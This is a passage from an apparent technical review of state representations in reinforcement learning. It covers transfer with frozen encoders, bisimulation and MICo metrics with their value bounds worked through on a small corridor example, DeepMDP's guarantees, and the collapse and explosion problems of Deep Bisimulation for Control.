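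In their other test, they changed the effects of actions but kept the irrelevant feature irrelevant. They froze the hidden layer, reset the output layer and trained it on the modified grid. Errors in the new action-values tended to be lower when distances in the frozen layer reflected the old action-values less and the bisimulation metric more. This pattern is hard to interpret among ordinary networks of different sizes, because the larger layers, whose distances reflected value less, were also more flexible. Networks of the same size with and without the extra loss are easier to compare, and the extra loss reduced their errors except in very small layers.

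### Why grouping by value can harm transfer

Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right in a large open grid. Square A is one step right of the goal and three steps up, and square B is three steps right and one up. Both are four steps from the goal, and in both the agent should go left or down. Each of the four actions has the same value in A as in B, so a network trained for this goal could give both squares the same vector without performing any worse.

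If the goal then moves to the square two steps right and two up from its old position, the agent should go right or down from A and left or up from B. If the encoder is frozen and gives A and B the same vector, any action the agent picks for that vector will take it away from the goal in one of the two squares. Retraining on top of the encoder cannot fix this, because the information that distinguishes A from B is gone.

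To test this kind of transfer, Wang and colleagues trained DQNs on images to reach one goal in a 15×15 maze. They then froze each representation and trained a new value network on top of it for each of 173 goal locations, including the original one. They compared 30 designs, most of which added a prediction task to the initial training, and ran each five times, giving 150 representations and 25,950 combinations of representation and task. They counted a representation as transferring if the new agent learned faster than one trained from scratch.

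The activation function made the largest difference. Wang and colleagues compared ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, with fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which converts each number into 20 mostly inactive units. Many ReLU representations did very well on goals similar to the original but much worse than learning from scratch on dissimilar ones. Almost all FTA representations beat learning from scratch, and their performance barely changed with the similarity of the goal. FTA produced 640 features and the basic ReLU network had 32, but a ReLU network with 640 features showed the same decline on dissimilar goals, so the number of features alone doesn't explain FTA's advantage there.

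The measured properties suggest that specialisation is part of the explanation. Diversity is high if a representation keeps states apart even though their values are similar, and every FTA representation was more diverse than every ReLU one. Every FTA representation also scored higher than every ReLU one on complexity reduction, which is high if value changes slowly with latent distance, although differences in scale could account for part of that gap.

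Higher scores did not always mean better transfer, however. Among ReLU representations, transfer clearly dropped at low complexity reduction and low diversity. FTA representations scored high on both, but the three that transferred best had some of the lowest scores in that group. Across the study, the best representations combined high complexity reduction with medium diversity, and none had an extreme score on any property. These are correlations across different designs, and Wang and colleagues did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed.

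One of the additional tasks comes closer to an intervention. It required the network to predict values for five other goals, at the centre and corners of the maze, while it learned to reach the main one. Two squares with equal values for one goal will usually differ for at least one of the others, so this task should discourage the network from merging them. Its effect on transfer depended on the activation function. It gave the best transfer of any ReLU design, but with FTA it made transfer worse, and the distances between successive states grew relative to those between random states.

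Even in the successful representations, values for new goals were not a simple function of the features. When Wang and colleagues trained only a linear function on top of the frozen features, no representation beat learning from scratch, and transfer required a small nonlinear network.

They then repeated the measurements on Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, in Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained it on each game's default mode for 200 million frames, froze the representation and trained a new value function on other modes of the same game, which change features such as the speed and type of traffic. Using the learned representation generally worked better than learning from scratch, while using a frozen random one mostly failed. The trained networks had much higher complexity reduction than untrained ones, but only slightly higher diversity. In Space Invaders and Breakout,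 training also moved successive states further apart relative to random pairs. A good agent's representation therefore need not place each state near the next one, even though their values are usually similar.

### When acting and predicting value use separate encoders

A DQN uses the same representation to estimate values and to choose actions. In actor-critic agents, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the value of the actor's policy. The two often share an encoder, but *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when each has its own.

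They define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct vectors. For the critic, this means that states of equal value share a vector, while for the actor, states with the same best action do. In the corridor, the actor would merge cells 1 and 2, where the best action is right, and cells 4 and 5, where it is left. The critic would merge the cells of equal value, 2 with 4 and 1 with 5. The two groupings have no pair in common, so a shared encoder that serves both has to give each of the four cells its own vector.

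Real networks don't necessarily compress this far, so Garcin and colleagues measured the information that trained encoders retain. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method, on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. The table gives the change in mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, relative to a shared encoder.

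| What the representation reveals | Actor's own encoder | Critic's own encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

With separate encoders, the actor and critic clearly specialise, but less in value than one might expect, because separation increased the information about value in both. They differ most in what they encode about the dynamics. The critic's vectors contain a great deal of information about which states follow each other, while the actor's contain almost none compared with a shared encoder's.

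However, Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information, which shows what each encoder retains but not the distances between states. Their results therefore do not show whether the critic places states of equal value closer together than the actor does.

Garcin and colleagues identify another way in which value information can harm generalisation. They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The value of a state depends on how many parts remain, and this number differs between levels. A representation that captures value therefore also captures information about the level, which an actor can use to memorise the training levels. They prove an upper bound on how much performance the actor loses on new levels, and this bound grows with the information the actor holds about the training levels. But they also cite earlier experiments in which training the actor's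 encoder on value improved generalisation, so the harm depends on whether the value information is specific to particular levels.

### Value gradients in two dimensions

If spare directions allow a network to keep states of equal value apart, removing most of them should make the arrangement of states reflect value more closely. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) used a fixed projection to reduce the encoder's output to k numbers, and passed only those numbers to the parts of the agent that estimate values and choose actions. On classic control tasks, such as swinging up a two-link pendulum, agents performed as well with k = 2 as without the restriction, but with k = 1 they did clearly worse or failed.

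Each state is represented by two numbers, so the latent space can be plotted directly, without the distortions of t-SNE. For the pendulum and a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, the vectors lay along a thin band, and estimated value changed smoothly along it. States where the agent chose different actions occupied partly overlapping regions of the band.

Some of this order may come from how Todorov and Sabatelli collected the states. They plotted states from evaluation runs and coloured them by the agent's own value estimates. A competent pendulum agent moves steadily towards its goal, so states arranged only by time would also show a smooth rise in value. In Freeway, the agent moved back and forth along the band as it waited and crossed, which makes time a less likely explanation.

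Given a third dimension, the vectors stayed close to a two-dimensional surface and spread only slightly in the extra direction. That spread did not follow the value estimates, so states with similar estimates could now differ in that direction. The agents performed no better with the third dimension. A typical Atari network has hundreds of extra dimensions available.

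## When does a small distance guarantee a small difference in value?

Even when a network is trained to predict value, its latent distances need not reflect differences in value. Theorists have instead defined distances between states from the environment alone and proved that states close together under them must have similar values. The best-known distance of this kind is the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a paper they first presented in 2004.

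### The definition

Two states are bisimilar if every action pays the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, give an example from the Atari game Asteroids, where the colours of the asteroids vary at random and have no effect on play. Two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar. The relation is all or nothing, however, and a difference of 0.001 in a single reward breaks it. The bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from being bisimilar:

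d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ · W(P(s,a), P(t,a)) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s,a) gives the probability of each possible next state. Because the distance takes the maximum over actions, one action with different consequences is enough to put two states far apart.

W is the Wasserstein, or Kantorovich, distance between two probability distributions. Ferns and colleagues explain it as a shipping problem. One distribution gives the supply at each state and the other gives the demand. Moving one unit from state u to state v costs d(u,v), and W is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets all the demand. Suppose an action taken in s leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B with probability 0.3, while the same action taken in t leads to each with probability 0.5. The cheapest plan moves 0.2 from A to B, so W = 0.2 × d(A,B). If the action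 has only one possible outcome from s and one from t, W is the distance between those two outcomes.

The definition is circular, since W depends on the distance d that it helps to define. The distances can still be computed by setting them all to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round compares only immediate rewards, the second also includes rewards one step later, and so on. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the theorem that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the process converges to a single answer, the fixed point of the formula. If rewards differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, no distance can exceed 10, and 44 rounds bring every distance to within 0.1 of its final value.

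### Why the value gap can't exceed the distance

The proof compares two calculations round by round. The first applies the formula for d repeatedly, starting from d₀ = 0, to get d₁, d₂ and so on. The second is value iteration, a standard way to compute optimal values. It starts from V₀ = 0, and each round sets a state's value to the best available sum of reward and discounted average value of the next state. The proof shows that |Vₙ(s) − Vₙ(t)| ≤ dₙ(s,t) after every round.

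1. Before the first round, both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds after n rounds. The next value of each state is a maximum over actions, and two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference for any single action. So it is enough to compare s and t under the same action.
3. For one action, the gap is at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference between two averages of Vₙ, one over the next states from s and one over the next states from t.
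4. Take the cheapest shipping plan between the two sets of next states. Moving an amount of probability from u to v changes the average of Vₙ by at most that amount times |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)|, which is at most that amount times dₙ(u,v). Adding up all the moves, the two averages differ by at most W.
5. The gap after n + 1 rounds is therefore at most the formula for dₙ₊₁(s,t).

As n grows, Vₙ approaches the optimal value V* and dₙ approaches d, which leaves

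|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t)

This is "near implies similar" with a constant of 1, meaning that the difference in value is at most the distance. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the metric to continuous states and shows that optimal value still varies continuously with it.

Steps 3 and 4 also hold for each action separately, so the metric also limits differences in optimal action-value. If s and t are 0.05 apart, an agent in t that takes the best action for s, and acts optimally afterwards, loses at most 0.1. That action may be worth up to 0.05 less in t than in s, and the best action in t may be worth up to 0.05 more than the best action in s.

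Nothing in the proof works in reverse. Two states can have exactly equal values and still be far apart.

### The corridor's distances

To compute the metric for the corridor, we need to treat the end of the episode as a state, E, which the agent never leaves and where every action gives a reward of 0. Cell 2 is at distance 1 from E, because going right gives a reward of 1 in cell 2 and 0 in E, and both lead to E. Cell 1 is at distance 0.9 from E, because going right leads to cell 2 one step later. By symmetry, cell 4 is at distance 1 and cell 5 is at distance 0.9.

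Cells 2 and 4 have equal value, but the distance between them is 1.81. Going right from cell 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right from cell 4 gives a reward of 0 and leads to cell 5. The difference for going right is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, and going left gives the same result by symmetry.

Going left leads to cell 1 from both cell 1 and cell 2, so that action gives a distance of 0. Going right from cell 1 gives a reward of 0 and leads to cell 2, while going right from cell 2 gives a reward of 1 and leads to E. The distance between cells 1 and 2 is therefore the difference in reward plus 0.9 times the distance between cell 2 and E, which is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. This is larger than the distance between cells 2 and 4, even though cells 1 and 2 are neighbours, share a best action and differ in value by only 0.1.

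The guarantee holds here, but its bound of 1.9 is useless. Every value in the corridor lies between 0 and 1, so we know without computing a metric that two values differ by at most 1. The bound is tight for cell 2 and E, which are 1 apart and differ in value by exactly 1.

The bound is loose because the metric takes the absolute value of the reward difference at each step. From cell 2 the agent collects its reward now, and from cell 1 it collects the same reward one step later. When the values are subtracted, the two rewards nearly cancel, leaving 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The metric instead adds the sizes of the two mismatches, which gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The same thing happens with any two states that lead to similar rewards at slightly different times.

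A distance that bounds the value gap only loosely can still rank pairs of states sensibly. Over the six pairs of non-goal cells, the correlation between bisimulation distance and value gap is 0.71, compared with −0.43 for distance in position. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only four cells.

Published distances also come on different scales. Ferns and colleagues suggest weighting the reward part of the formula by 1 − γ and the next-state part by γ. With these weights, all the corridor's distances are a tenth as large, so cells 2 and 4 are 0.181 apart. The value gap is then at most ten times the distance, and the weighted distance itself is not always an upper bound on the gap.

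The same factor weakens the guarantee for merging states. Suppose a program groups states within a weighted distance ε of a chosen centre and computes optimal values for the groups. According to Ferns and colleagues, the value of a group differs from the value of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 10, and the bound guarantees an error below 1 only when ε is below 0.005.

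Ferns and colleagues tested merging on a 5×5 grid. A second bound, based on average distances within each group, was much tighter than 2ε/(1 − γ)² and followed the shape of the true error well as ε changed, though it also loosened as γ increased. They then replaced the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which measures how much probability differs between two distributions but ignores how similar the states are. Total variation ran 100 to 10,000 times faster, but at high discount factors it jumped from merging nothing to merging the whole grid.

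### Versions that merge more states

The bisimulation metric bounds differences in value only under the best policy. Suppose that in two identical states, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on and the other gives 0. The distance between the states is 0, but if a policy picks the first action in one state and the second in the other, their values under that policy are 10 and 0 at γ = 0.9. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a different example and notes that this limits the metric's usefulness for a learning agent that doesn't yet act optimally.

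The on-policy bisimulation metric fixes this by comparing only what one policy π does:

d^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ · W(P^π(s), P^π(t))

Here r^π(s) is the average reward in s under π, and P^π(s) gives the probabilities of the next states. The proof above still holds without step 2, so the difference in value under π is at most d^π.

Under the corridor's best policy, an agent starting in cell 2 or cell 4 collects 1 and finishes. The on-policy distance between these cells is therefore 0, even though the agent goes right in one and left in the other. An encoder that reproduced this metric exactly would merge them, making it as useless for choosing actions as the encoder that represents each cell by its value. The on-policy metric doesn't preserve the guarantee about borrowing another state's best action, because it never compares the same action in two states.

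The distance also changes with the policy. Under "always go right", cells 2 and 4 are 1 apart, which is exactly their difference in value. So if an agent tries to match its latent distances to this metric during training, the distances it has to match change as its policy improves.

The on-policy metric can separate states of equal value, because two states are at distance zero only if their rewards also arrive at the same time. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 a step later, with no rewards after that. At γ = 0.9 both states have value 0.9, but their on-policy distance is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

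Another version, lax bisimulation, compares all actions but allows an action in one state to match a different action in the other. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) review it among earlier metrics in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*. In the corridor, it matches "right" in cell 2 with "left" in cell 4, and so captures the mirror symmetry between the two halves.

| Cells | Value gap | Bisimulation | On-policy, best policy | Lax bisimulation |
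|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns look alike, but for different reasons. Lax bisimulation merges cells 2 and 4 because the corridor is symmetric. A trapdoor in cell 5 that reduced the agent's reward by 3 would break the symmetry, and the lax distance would no longer be 0. The on-policy distance would stay at 0 because the best policy never goes from cell 4 to cell 5.

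### Different environments and no discount

All of these metrics compare states within one environment, but moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot requires comparing states across two. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) apply the same recursive formula to two environments that share a set of actions, taking the rewards and next states of s from one and those of t from the other. They prove that the optimal values of s and t, each in its own environment, differ by at most this distance.

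For example, if a second corridor has a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, the distance is 0.2 between cell 2 and its counterpart and 0.18 between cell 1 and its counterpart. Both distances equal the true gaps in value. The bound is tight here because the rewards arrive at the same time in both corridors, so the distance doesn't add up differences that should cancel.

Tao and colleagues also prove that the new distance is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality, so the distance from one environment to another is at most the sum of the distances through a third. They give a shortcut for estimating the distance between a state and its counterpart from only the largest changes in reward and in transition probabilities. But for the two corridors, the shortcut gives 2, which is ten times the largest actual distance. From these properties they derive a limit on how much reward a policy can lose when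 it moves to the new environment.

The usual construction also requires a discount factor γ below 1, because at γ = 1 the rounds no longer shrink the error. Many tasks, such as reaching a goal or running a machine indefinitely, have no natural discount factor. For two states that give no reward and always lead back to themselves, the formula at γ = 1 requires only that their distance equal itself, so any number satisfies it. If one of them instead gave a reward of 1 at every step, the distance would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible for any finite number.

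Zurek and colleagues replace the fixed point with a game between a challenger and a matcher. Given a pair of states, the challenger picks one state and an action in it. The matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from a next pair. The distance is the challenger's total score when both play optimally, and it is well defined without a discount. Restricting the matcher to the challenger's action gives the original bisimulation metric.

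The distance can be infinite, in which case the bound on value holds but gives no information. Zurek and colleagues devote much of their analysis to when the distance stays finite. They also introduce directed versions, in which the distance from s to t can differ from the distance from t to s, and these stay finite in more environments. For total reward, the distance bounds the gap in optimal value between two states as long as those values are finite. For average reward, it bounds how much better it is to start in one state than in the other, provided that the best long-run average is the same from every state.

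A finite distance can still be uninformative. Without a discount, all four cells of the corridor have value 1, since the agent loses nothing by arriving late. If the matcher must copy the challenger's action, as in the original bisimulation metric, every pair is 2 apart. If the matcher may choose a different action, the mirror-image pairs (2 and 4, 1 and 5) are 0 apart, but the other pairs are still 2 apart.

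### MICo, a distance that an agent can learn from samples

The exact metrics are slow to compute. With S states and A actions, one round of the bisimulation formula takes on the order of S⁵ × A operations in practice, according to Castro and colleagues. The formula also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have. The agent observes only which state follows each action it takes.

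Averaging the distance between sampled next states can overestimate the Wasserstein distance, however much data an agent has. Suppose two states each lead to A or B with equal probability. The two sets of probabilities are identical, so W = 0. But if we independently draw one next state for each, the draws differ half of the time, and the average distance between them is half of d(A,B).

The distance that Castro and colleagues propose, MICo (for "matching under independent couplings"), makes this average part of the definition:

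U(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ · E[ U(s′, t′) ]

The next states s′ and t′ are independent draws under the policy π. The formula has the same structure as the one for value, with a pair of states treated as a single state and the difference in their rewards as its reward. U is then the value of the pair, so standard algorithms for learning values from samples can learn it. Each update takes two recorded steps, from s to s′ with reward r₁ and from t to t′ with reward r₂, and moves the estimate of U(s,t) a little towards |r₁ − r₂| + γU(s′,t′). One round of the exact calculation takes about S⁴ operations. For 1,000 states and four actions, this is 4,000 times fewer than bisimulation takes.

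Castro and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if rewards depend only on the state. The condition matters because the average difference between two random rewards can be larger than the difference between their averages. When the condition fails, the learned distances are too large, so the bound on value would still hold but be looser.

The bound has a short proof. Under π, the difference in value between s and t is the difference in reward plus γ times the average difference in value between the next states, s′ and t′. If U bounds the difference at the next step, it also bounds the difference at the current step, so the difference in value between s and t is at most U(s,t).

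Unusually, MICo can assign a positive distance between a state and itself. Castro and colleagues illustrate MICo with two states, x and y. State x gives a reward of 1 and then leads to x or y with equal probability, while y gives a reward of 0 forever. At γ = 0.9, the value of x is about 1.82 and that of y is 0. The MICo distance between them is also about 1.82, so its bound on the difference in value is exact. But the distance from x to itself is about 1.06, because two independent runs from x can soon end up in different states. Self-distance is zero if the policy and environment are deterministic, or if random transitions lead only to states with the same rewards.

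No ordinary distance between vectors can represent this, since every vector is at distance zero from itself. Castro and colleagues split U into two parts. The length of a state's vector represents its self-distance, and the angle between two vectors represents what remains of U after subtracting half of each state's self-distance. For x and y, the remainder is 1.82 − 0.53 = 1.29, which is less than their difference in value, so a small angle alone does not guarantee a small difference in value.

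On randomly generated MDPs with 100 random policies each, Castro and colleagues found that the remainder still exceeded the value gap on average, and by a smaller margin than U or the on-policy bisimulation metric. This is reassuring only about typical pairs, because the average excess can be positive even when many individual pairs violate the bound.

### DeepMDP, a bound for the network's own distances

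MICo and bisimulation methods first define a distance, then train a network to approximate it. Gelada and colleagues instead prove a bound directly for the latent distance of a trained encoder φ. Their DeepMDP is a world model that predicts the reward and the next state's vector from the current state's vector and an action. It has two losses. The reward loss L_R is the error in the predicted reward, and the transition loss L_P is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next vectors and the vectors of the real next states.

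Suppose that these losses are the worst over all states and actions, and that a policy picks its actions from the vector alone. Then for any action a,

|Q(s,a) − Q(t,a)| ≤ K · ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2(L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − γ)

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the model's own value function, which limits how fast predicted value can change with the vector. The proof goes from s to t in three legs. The true action-value in s is close to the model's prediction for φ(s), the predictions for φ(s) and φ(t) are close because value changes at a limited rate, and the prediction for φ(t) is close to the true action-value in t. The first and last legs each contribute half of the loss term.

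Two states with the same vector must have the same action-values if the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, the loss term remains no matter how close the vectors are. If K is 1, γ is 0.9 and both losses are 0.01, two states with identical vectors can differ in value by up to 0.38. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this limit to 3.98, though the values themselves can also be ten times larger.

In the corridor, the flaw in the encoder that represents each cell by its value shows up in the losses. Cells 2 and 4 share a vector, but going right gives a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. Any reward predicted from that vector is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of the cells. This makes the loss term at least 10, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee for this encoder.

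The bound also needs K to be reasonably small. Gelada and colleagues show that for the model's best policy, K is at most K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P are the Lipschitz constants of the predicted rewards and next vectors. One step can multiply the distance between two vectors by at most K_P. With K_R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on K is 10 if steps never increase distances (K_P = 1) and 100 if they can increase them by 10%. Above about 11%, γK_P exceeds 1 and the formula gives no limit. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that assuming γK_P is below 1 is relatively strong, but add that the assumption is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time. The corridor is an example. If cell 3 stands for the end of the episode, going right leaves cell 3 in place but takes cell 4 to cell 5, which doubles the distance between them. The formula then gives no limit on K, even though value changes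 smoothly with position.

A further difficulty is that nobody can measure the worst loss over all states of a large environment. Training minimises an average over the states that the agent visits. For that case Gelada and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the error term is

(L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − γ) · (1/p(s) + 1/p(t))

and p(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s. Take the same numbers as before, with average losses of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, in a world of 100 equally common states. The error term is 0.19 × 200 = 38. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two values differ by more than 10, so the guarantee for any particular pair is already empty, and an Atari game has vastly more than 100 screens. The average error over visited states is a different matter, since it stays below 0.19. Low training losses therefore support a claim about typical states but not about the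 two states that someone happens to be comparing.

Gelada and colleagues also connect the two approaches by showing that the bisimulation distance between two states is at most a constant times their latent distance, plus a term for the worst-case losses. So if those losses are small, states with nearby latent vectors are nearly bisimilar. The bound still allows the encoder to place bisimilar states far apart, so a large latent distance does not imply a large bisimulation distance.

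### What is lost between the exact metric and the network

An encoder trained to match a bisimulation or MICo distance only approximates it, and such training has had mixed results. If the network's distance is within δ of the exact distance for every pair of states, the difference in value between two states is at most the network's distance plus δ. An overestimated distance is still a valid, though looser, bound on the difference in value, but an underestimated one can make two states that differ greatly in value look close.

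Measuring δ requires the exact metric, which is usually unavailable. Researchers can instead measure how closely the network's distances satisfy the recursive formula. Small errors in satisfying it can accumulate, because the target for each pair includes the network's own estimate for the next pair, which includes the estimate for the pair after that. If the distances miss their targets by up to 0.05 for every pair and γ is 0.99, the total error can reach 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 5. As with DeepMDP, training controls the average error over sampled pairs rather than the largest error.

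Even unlimited training may leave an error, because Euclidean distances can't reproduce every metric. The corridor with its end state E is an example. Cell 1 is 0.9 from E, cell 2 is 1 from E, and the two cells are 1.9 apart, so E must lie on the straight line between them. Cells 1 and 2 are then in opposite directions from E, so the angles at E between cells 1 and 4 and between cells 2 and 4 must add up to 180°. But a distance of 1.81 between cells 2 and 4 requires an angle of about 130°, and the same distance between cells 1 and 4 requires about 145°. No encoder can reproduce all these distances, however many dimensions it uses.

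## Does training an encoder on behavioural distance work?

Agents that train their encoders to match a bisimulation metric often earn higher returns (total reward per episode) than other agents, especially when irrelevant video plays behind a simulated robot. There is much less evidence that their latent distances actually match the metric, or that matching it raises the return. Luo and colleagues compared seven agents, five of which used a behavioural distance in training. One of the other two did as well as the best of those five once its encoder included a normalisation layer.

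An encoder can be trained to match behavioural distances when the exact metric is available, as it was in the grid world of Albers and colleagues. An agent that learns from images has to estimate the metric while it learns everything else, which causes most of the difficulty.

### One training step of Deep Bisimulation for Control

The best-known method is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. The agent records each step it takes (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay buffer. To train the encoder, it then does the following:

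1. It draws a batch of recorded steps and pairs each one with another from a shuffled copy of the batch.
2. It encodes both states in a pair and adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two vectors. This sum, the L1 distance, is the latent distance.
3. It takes the difference between the two recorded rewards.
4. A learned dynamics model predicts the next vector for each state, as a Gaussian distribution with a centre and a spread. The agent computes the distance between the two distributions.
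5. It adds the reward difference to γ times the distance from step 4. The sum is the target.
6. It changes the encoder's weights to shrink the squared gap between latent distance and target, while treating the target as a fixed number.

In symbols,

loss = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

where P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are the predicted distributions. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. If their spreads are equal, it is the Euclidean distance between their centres.

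Suppose the two vectors are (1.0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1), so their latent distance is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The rewards are 1 and 0.4, and the predicted next vectors have centres at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4) with equal spreads, so W₂ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the target is 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. The latent distance is slightly above the target, so the step moves the vectors closer together.

DBC chooses its actions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions. The behavioural-distance loss, the critic's loss and the loss that trains the dynamics model to predict the next vector all change the encoder. If DBC earns a high return, any of the three could be responsible.

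### Higher returns, and little evidence about distances

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots shown against plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles or natural video. An agent that learns to reconstruct its images generally did best on plain backgrounds. When circles were added, DBC's returns held steady while other agents' returns began to fall. DBC did substantially better than the other agents on natural video.

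They also trained agents to drive along a simulated highway among 20 other vehicles. DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, the method from the last section that learns to predict rewards and next vectors. DBC succeeded in 24% of episodes, SAC in 12% and DeepMDP in 17%, though DeepMDP had milder crashes.

The evidence about distances is weaker. On a t-SNE map of DBC's vectors, images with similar robot poses lie close together even when their backgrounds look very different, while an autoencoder's map places the same pairs far apart. This suggests that DBC learned to ignore the background, but t-SNE can't show whether latent distances match the metric. Zhang and colleagues define the largest gap between latent distances and the metric, but could not measure it because they did not have the exact metric.

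### Why the target can mislead the encoder

The target in step 5 depends on the encoder's own output, so an encoder can reach zero loss with the wrong distances. If every reward so far is zero, an encoder that gives all states the same vector fits the target perfectly. This failure, called collapse, is a particular risk when rewards are sparse, because a new agent may go a long time without finding any.

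*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows how the average distance depends on the rewards. Suppose transitions are deterministic and two states are drawn independently from those the policy visits in the long run. Their average on-policy bisimulation distance then equals their average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. For example, if an agent spends 1% of its time in states with reward 1 and the rest in states with reward 0, two such states differ in reward by about 0.02 on average. At γ = 0.99, their average distance is about 2, although the largest possible distance is 100. If the agent never reaches the reward, the average distance is 0.

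Once the encoder has collapsed, the agent can also have trouble recovering. The on-policy metric changes whenever the policy changes, and Zhang and colleagues' proof that it converges assumes that the policy keeps improving. But the policy gets its input from the encoder. If the encoder gives every state the same vector, the policy can't tell states apart, and the agent may never find the rewards that would have separated them.

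Distances can also grow out of control. Suppose the dynamics model predicts next vectors that are 2% further apart than the current ones. At γ = 0.99, and with no difference in reward, the target is about 1% larger than the current distance. If the encoder matches the target each round and the model keeps making the same error, the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 500 rounds. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this kind of growth when they trained DBC to balance a pole with sparse rewards.

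DBC's loss also measures distance inconsistently, using L1 for current vectors and W₂, which is based on Euclidean distance, for predicted ones. In the example above, the centres of the predictions are 0.5 apart by Euclidean distance and 0.7 by L1. Using L1 for both would raise the target from 1.05 to 1.23, and the step would push the vectors apart instead of pulling them together. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the existing proofs of a unique metric don't cover this mixture.

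Even a perfect estimate of the on-policy metric might depend on the background. Luo and colleagues give the example of a state with two equally good actions, where an optimal policy could pick one action against a blue background and the other against a red one. If one action brings its reward sooner, the metric separates the two observations even though they have the same value. Luo and colleagues prove that irrelevant noise doesn't affect the on-policy metric if it doesn't affect the policy, but the training was supposed to produce such a policy.

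### What later methods changed

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent explosion by capping the length of every vector, including the predicted ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the cap is 50, half the largest possible distance. To prevent collapse, they give the agent a bonus reward for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, which creates reward differences before the agent finds any real reward. They also train the encoder so that another network can predict the agent's action from two successive vectors, which it could not do if the encoder gave every state the same vector.

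They tested these changes on the pole task, giving rewards only in 1% of the usual range of angles and adding random numbers to the observations. Plain SAC learned the task without the random numbers but failed when there were many of them, while the version with capped vectors and bonus rewards still succeeded. On a simulated running robot, the full method was slightly more sample-efficient than SAC when video played in the background, but did slightly worse without the video.

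These results are again about return. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested the distances by checking the formula for the average on the pole task. The ratio of distance to reward difference settled near the predicted value, so the learned distances had the right overall size. But an encoder could pass this check with the wrong pairs of states close together, because the average doesn't depend on which pairs are close. The bonus also changes what the distances are supposed to match. Until it fades, two states can be far apart because one is harder to predict, even if they are equally good for the task.

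MICo learns from recorded next states, so it needs no dynamics model, and it uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder to keep the target stable. SimSR, which Zang, Li and Wang proposed in 2022, builds on MICo but takes its next-state vectors from a learned model. SimSR also scales every vector to length 1 and uses cosine distance, which can't exceed 2. This prevents explosion, but as Luo and colleagues note, it also makes some correct distances impossible to represent. If two states differ in reward by more than 2, no SimSR encoder can place them far enough apart.

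RAP, which Chen and Pan proposed in the same year, corrects the reward difference. Suppose that in two identical states the policy picks at random between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, so the difference should be 0. But two sampled rewards differ half of the time, so the average sampled difference is 0.5. RAP estimates how much the reward varies within each state and subtracts it:

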